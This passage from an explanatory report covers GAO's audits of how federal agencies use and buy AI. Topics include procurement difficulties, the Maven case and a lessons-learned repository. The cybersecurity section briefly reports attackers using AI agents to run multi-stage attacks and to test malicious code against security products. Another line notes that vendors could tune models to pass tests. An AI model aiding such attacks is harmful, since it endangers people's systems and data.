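Wright came closer to giving advice in an interview about the review on August 28, 2025. According to the episode summary of Fed Gov Today's *From 32 to 282* (2025), she told the host, Francis Rose, that agencies should tie their adoption of AI to uses that serve their missions. She also explained why governing AI well takes people from legal, privacy, procurement and technical teams. Both points are sensible, and the need for a range of expertise fits the obstacles that officials described, which ranged from privacy law to computing power. The advice about missions is harder to apply, because most of the uses GAO counted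 were for internal support, and the inventories don't show whether a tool that saves staff time on paperwork also helps an agency do its main job better.

### GAO's technology assessments

The July 2025 report, on federal agencies' use of generative AI, was the fourth in a GAO series on generative AI. The first three were technology assessments. They covered the underlying technologies and their commercial applications (June 2024), how developers train and deploy generative AI (October 2024), and its environmental and human effects (April 2025).

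In a related assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on November 20, 2026, GAO found that AI lets attackers reach more targets, work faster and write more convincing fraudulent messages. Some attackers now use AI agents, which can carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. In one case from June 2026, attackers used several agents to find new techniques in security research and test malicious code against different security products.

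In a less sophisticated case from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial generative AI services to mount a widespread attack, and reportedly broke into devices using passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity. AI seems to have let an unskilled person attack on a large scale, but ordinary precautions would probably have kept the attacker out. GAO drew both cases from industry reporting.

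Defenders also benefit from generative AI, which they use to look for weaknesses in software code and to sort through large amounts of network data quickly. But GAO found that AI security tools are difficult to test, and that defenders lack data and guidance on how to use them. Its suggestions included expanding the environments where defenders can test AI and developing ways to govern it so that they can adopt it safely. GAO presented these as policy options, which, unlike recommendations, don't call on a particular agency to act.

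## The 2026 audit of how agencies buy AI

On April 13, 2026, GAO published its third AI audit with Wright's name on it, which examined how agencies buy all kinds of AI. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis requested the audit. Its contacts are Wright and William Russell, a director in GAO's contracting and national security acquisitions team.

The audit ran from October 2024 to April 2026. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions in depth: four at Defense, four at Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. One acquisition can involve many contracts, so the auditors read 44 contracts and agreements that agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. They also interviewed senior buyers and the officials who ran the projects. The Department of Commerce took part in the interviews,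 mainly because its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on how to test AI.

The auditors looked for civilian projects in public inventories and news reports, and for military ones in a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. They picked 13 projects that varied in technology, contract type, stage and effect on the public. Because the sample was chosen for variety, it can show that a problem exists but not how common it is across federal AI projects. GAO chose Defense and Homeland Security partly because their AI buying was relatively mature. Less experienced agencies may do worse, but the audit can't confirm that.

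### Choices for a buyer

An agency can begin an AI purchase with its own needs or with what a company offers. Homeland Security began with a need when it bought generative AI to help draft plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. GSA was buying software to track building maintenance when the vendor offered a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. Defining a need first is slower, but it gives the agency a chance to write contract terms for AI. An agency that accepts an unrequested tool gets it quickly but may have no agreed limit on its cost or standard for its performance.

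Agencies also choose a type of agreement. Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules. Homeland Security used these rules to place a fixed-price order for face-matching software that helps check travellers' identities at airports. Defense can also use "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from the rules. In July 2025 it signed agreements of this type, worth up to $200 million each, with four leading AI companies. These agreements can attract companies that are wary of the government's accounting requirements or its claims on their intellectual property. But they are less transparent, because some standard protections, such as clauses that let officials examine a contractor's costs, apply only if officials remember to include them.

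Finally, an agency can buy AI as a product, such as a software package, or as a service, in which the vendor keeps supplying the AI and its outputs. The Air Force bought support for its NIPRGPT chatbot as a service. GAO found that a service is often preferable, partly because AI systems learn continuously and so need continuous checking. That reason is too broad, since many models change only when the vendor updates them. But a service contract does make it easier to require the vendor to deal with those updates and with any changes in the data that a model has to handle.

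Agencies can combine any of these options with a new contract or an existing one. VA wrote a new contract for a tool to find signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. GSA's OneGov agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let other agencies buy on terms GSA has already negotiated. GAO judged it too soon to tell which approaches work best.

### Six difficulties

All five agencies told GAO that they faced the same six difficulties. Their answers match partly because the auditors kept the problems that most of the agencies had raised, grouped them into six areas, and then checked that all five agencies had them. The list does not show which problem is the worst.

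The first is a shortage of experts. Buyers of ordinary software can often check it against a list of features, but judging an AI proposal takes someone who can question how the vendor trained and tested the model. VA officials buying a tool to help assess benefits claims struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. At Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, a shortage of data scientists and security experts delayed work on a tool that detects unusual network activity.

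Rights to data are also harder to settle, because a vendor could use an agency's data to train products for other customers, and because someone has to own the model's output. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool that assesses disaster damage from aerial images, but did not obtain the rights needed to share the results with state and federal partners. In OMB's April 2025 memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB director Vought (2025) addressed the first problem by telling agencies to bar vendors permanently from training commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent.

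Ordinary purchasing is slow for a market that changes as fast as AI. VA leaders said a standard contract can take two years to award. A GSA official compared AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s, when a buyer might have committed to AltaVista just before Google took over. But buying quickly can also cause problems. FEMA bought its disaster-planning tool through an existing contract to meet a deadline, and then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase.

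It is also difficult to specify in a contract what an AI tool must do. A payroll program should calculate every salary correctly, but a model that reads benefits claims will make some mistakes, so the contract should state how many are acceptable and who will count them. VA officials said their department's standard contract language for AI was outdated and that its security terms did not protect veterans' information well enough. They wanted standard terms for the whole government.

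Testing has to continue after the purchase, because a model can become less reliable over time, a problem called model drift. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist. GSA tests the models in USAi, its chatbot platform for agencies, over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. For agencies that run their own tests, M-25-22 includes the sensible precaution of using data the vendor can't see, since a vendor could otherwise tune its model to pass.

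The last difficulty is cost. The Army rejected a proposal for AI targeting software in its XM-30 combat vehicle that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licensing fees alone. AI costs are also hard to predict because they can depend on how much people use a tool and on the price of computing power. Army officials on another project, Linchpin, said buyers often budget for training a model but forget the infrastructure that keeps it running. GSA chose to pay for USAi by use because it expected most employees to use it only lightly. Paying by use saves money only if that expectation is correct, and GSA warns buyers that usage costs can grow quickly without monitoring.

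Low introductory prices can hide these costs. FedScoop reported that heavy discounts on AI tools under OneGov were due to end on September 30, 2026. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement expert at George Washington University, warned in March that the real costs come later, as agencies grow dependent on a tool and lose bargaining power. In September GSA announced a new ChatGPT deal with half-price usage and no minimum order. Under this deal, agencies don't risk paying for unused access, but they could still come to depend on ChatGPT before the price rises.

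GAO matched each of the six difficulties to guidance in M-25-22, but guidance can't solve all of them. For example, the memo tells agencies to assemble teams with varied expertise, which does little to help an agency that can't hire data scientists.

### Maven, from requirement to monitoring

GAO's account of Maven covers more stages than its accounts of the other 12 acquisitions. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, part of the Department of Defense, uses Maven to search images for possible targets, which people then assess. A wrong identification could contribute to an attack on the wrong place, so careless buying is more dangerous with Maven than with an office chatbot.

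The Defense Department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology as quickly as possible. Vendors were supposed to deliver work every week, but officials found they could not hold the vendors accountable because the early contracts did not clearly define what the AI had to do.

Officials then gave small contracts to several vendors and tested the results before committing to larger ones. They brought lawyers, program staff and contracting staff together for two days to discuss data rights. Later contracts had more specific terms on data ownership, although officials still wanted more training. Their teams planned the work weekly and delivered it in 90-day cycles. Officials also studied costs over time to estimate how much it would cost to keep Maven running.

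For monitoring, officials were adding performance requirements to the next contracts so they could compare what vendors delivered with what users needed. These changes are sensible, but GAO relied largely on the officials' accounts and gave no figures for Maven's accuracy. The case therefore shows how a program can improve its contracts, but not whether the AI got better at identifying targets.

### A repository with too few lessons to put in it

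Other agencies could avoid Maven's early mistakes if they knew about them. M-25-22 gave GSA 200 days, until October 20, 2025, to build an online repository, open only to executive branch agencies, for sharing knowledge about buying AI. Vought wrote that agencies "should contribute" material, which could include standard contract clauses and negotiated prices.

GAO's main finding was that Defense, Homeland Security, VA and GSA were not ready to do this, because none of them systematically collected lessons from their AI purchases. VA dropped its suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 after deciding that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Officials recorded no lessons, although VA had several other AI projects for preventing suicide. FEMA officials learned that their damage-assessment tool was poor at distinguishing types of homes, and expected it to do worse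 in regions unlike those in its training images. They suggested ways to improve its accuracy to the vendor but did not document these suggestions. Homeland Security reported in February 2026 that FEMA had retired the tool, so a future buyer of a similar tool may have to rediscover its flaws.

GAO reasoned that agencies can't share lessons they haven't recorded. Officials said they hadn't recorded them because their policies didn't require it, and GAO checked the policies and found no such requirement. OMB's guidance depends on agencies putting it into their own policies, and GAO had previously found that VA missed billions of dollars in savings because it hadn't fully done so with other OMB purchasing guidance. GAO therefore recommended that all four agencies change their policies to require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including good contract clauses, and submit them to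 the repository.

The officials' explanation is the weakest part of the argument, since people short of time and expertise might not write useful lessons even if a policy required them to. But encouragement alone had not worked. Since 2022, GSA's own AI guide had stressed the value of lessons learned. In June 2022, Defense assigned staff to develop a toolkit with standard contract language for AI, but the toolkit was reportedly still unfinished in September 2025.

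GAO's evidence on the policies also dates from September 2025, three months before OMB's deadline for agencies to update them. GAO did not report whether any of the four agencies had fixed its policy by the deadline, although Homeland Security and VA were still promising changes in early 2026. The agencies may not have broken OMB's rules, because M-25-22 encourages sharing but does not explicitly require agencies to collect lessons. It also exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems, so it probably does not apply to Maven, one of two acquisitions, along with USAi, that GAO cited as examples of useful lessons.

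### Would buyers use the lessons?

GAO's recommendations cover collecting and submitting lessons, but they don't require anyone to read them. Under M-25-22, agencies need only "seek to" draw on shared knowledge when they research the market.

Agencies do seem to want shared lessons. Officials at all the agencies told GAO that they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own, and that lessons and vetted contract terms from other buyers would help. GSA reused terms from earlier AI purchases for USAi, so buyers will use past work at least when it comes from their own agency. But officials who have to file lessons may write vague ones, especially about their own mistakes. Lessons about a particular model will also go out of date quickly, though a good clause on data rights could be useful for years. GAO could also have asked agencies to make buyers record which earlier lessons they had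 checked before each purchase.

Standard contract terms are a more direct solution, because buyers don't have to search for the lesson. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a GSA clause that took effect on October 19 and requires vendors to tell the government within seven days about significant changes that make a model less accurate, more biased or less safe. The government can also run its own automated tests of a language model and suspend its use at any time. The clause gives buyers some of the terms they wanted, but the notice rule may not cover a model that gets worse because its data has changed, without the vendor altering it.

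### What the agencies promised

All four agencies agreed with GAO. The plans below come from their letters, which GAO printed with the audit.

| Agency | Planned steps | Target date | Status, mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | None given | None given | Open |
| Homeland Security | Add a section on collecting lessons to its AI procurement guide and revise other policies as needed | July 31, 2026 | Open |
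| GSA | "Has a plan", with no details | None given | Open |
| VA | Set up a process, then update its policies on what to submit and when | August 1, 2026 | Open |

GAO wrote that all four agencies had identified plans, but in its letter the Defense Department agreed with the recommendation without identifying any. GSA's vagueness matters more because GSA runs the repository and OMB wants agencies to do more of their buying through GSA.

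These are the latest statuses known from GAO, and they predate both deadlines, so Homeland Security and VA may have finished since. Homeland Security may also have lost time to a shutdown after it sent GAO its plan on February 13, 2026. A White House list of OMB memos includes one on reopening the department on April 30.
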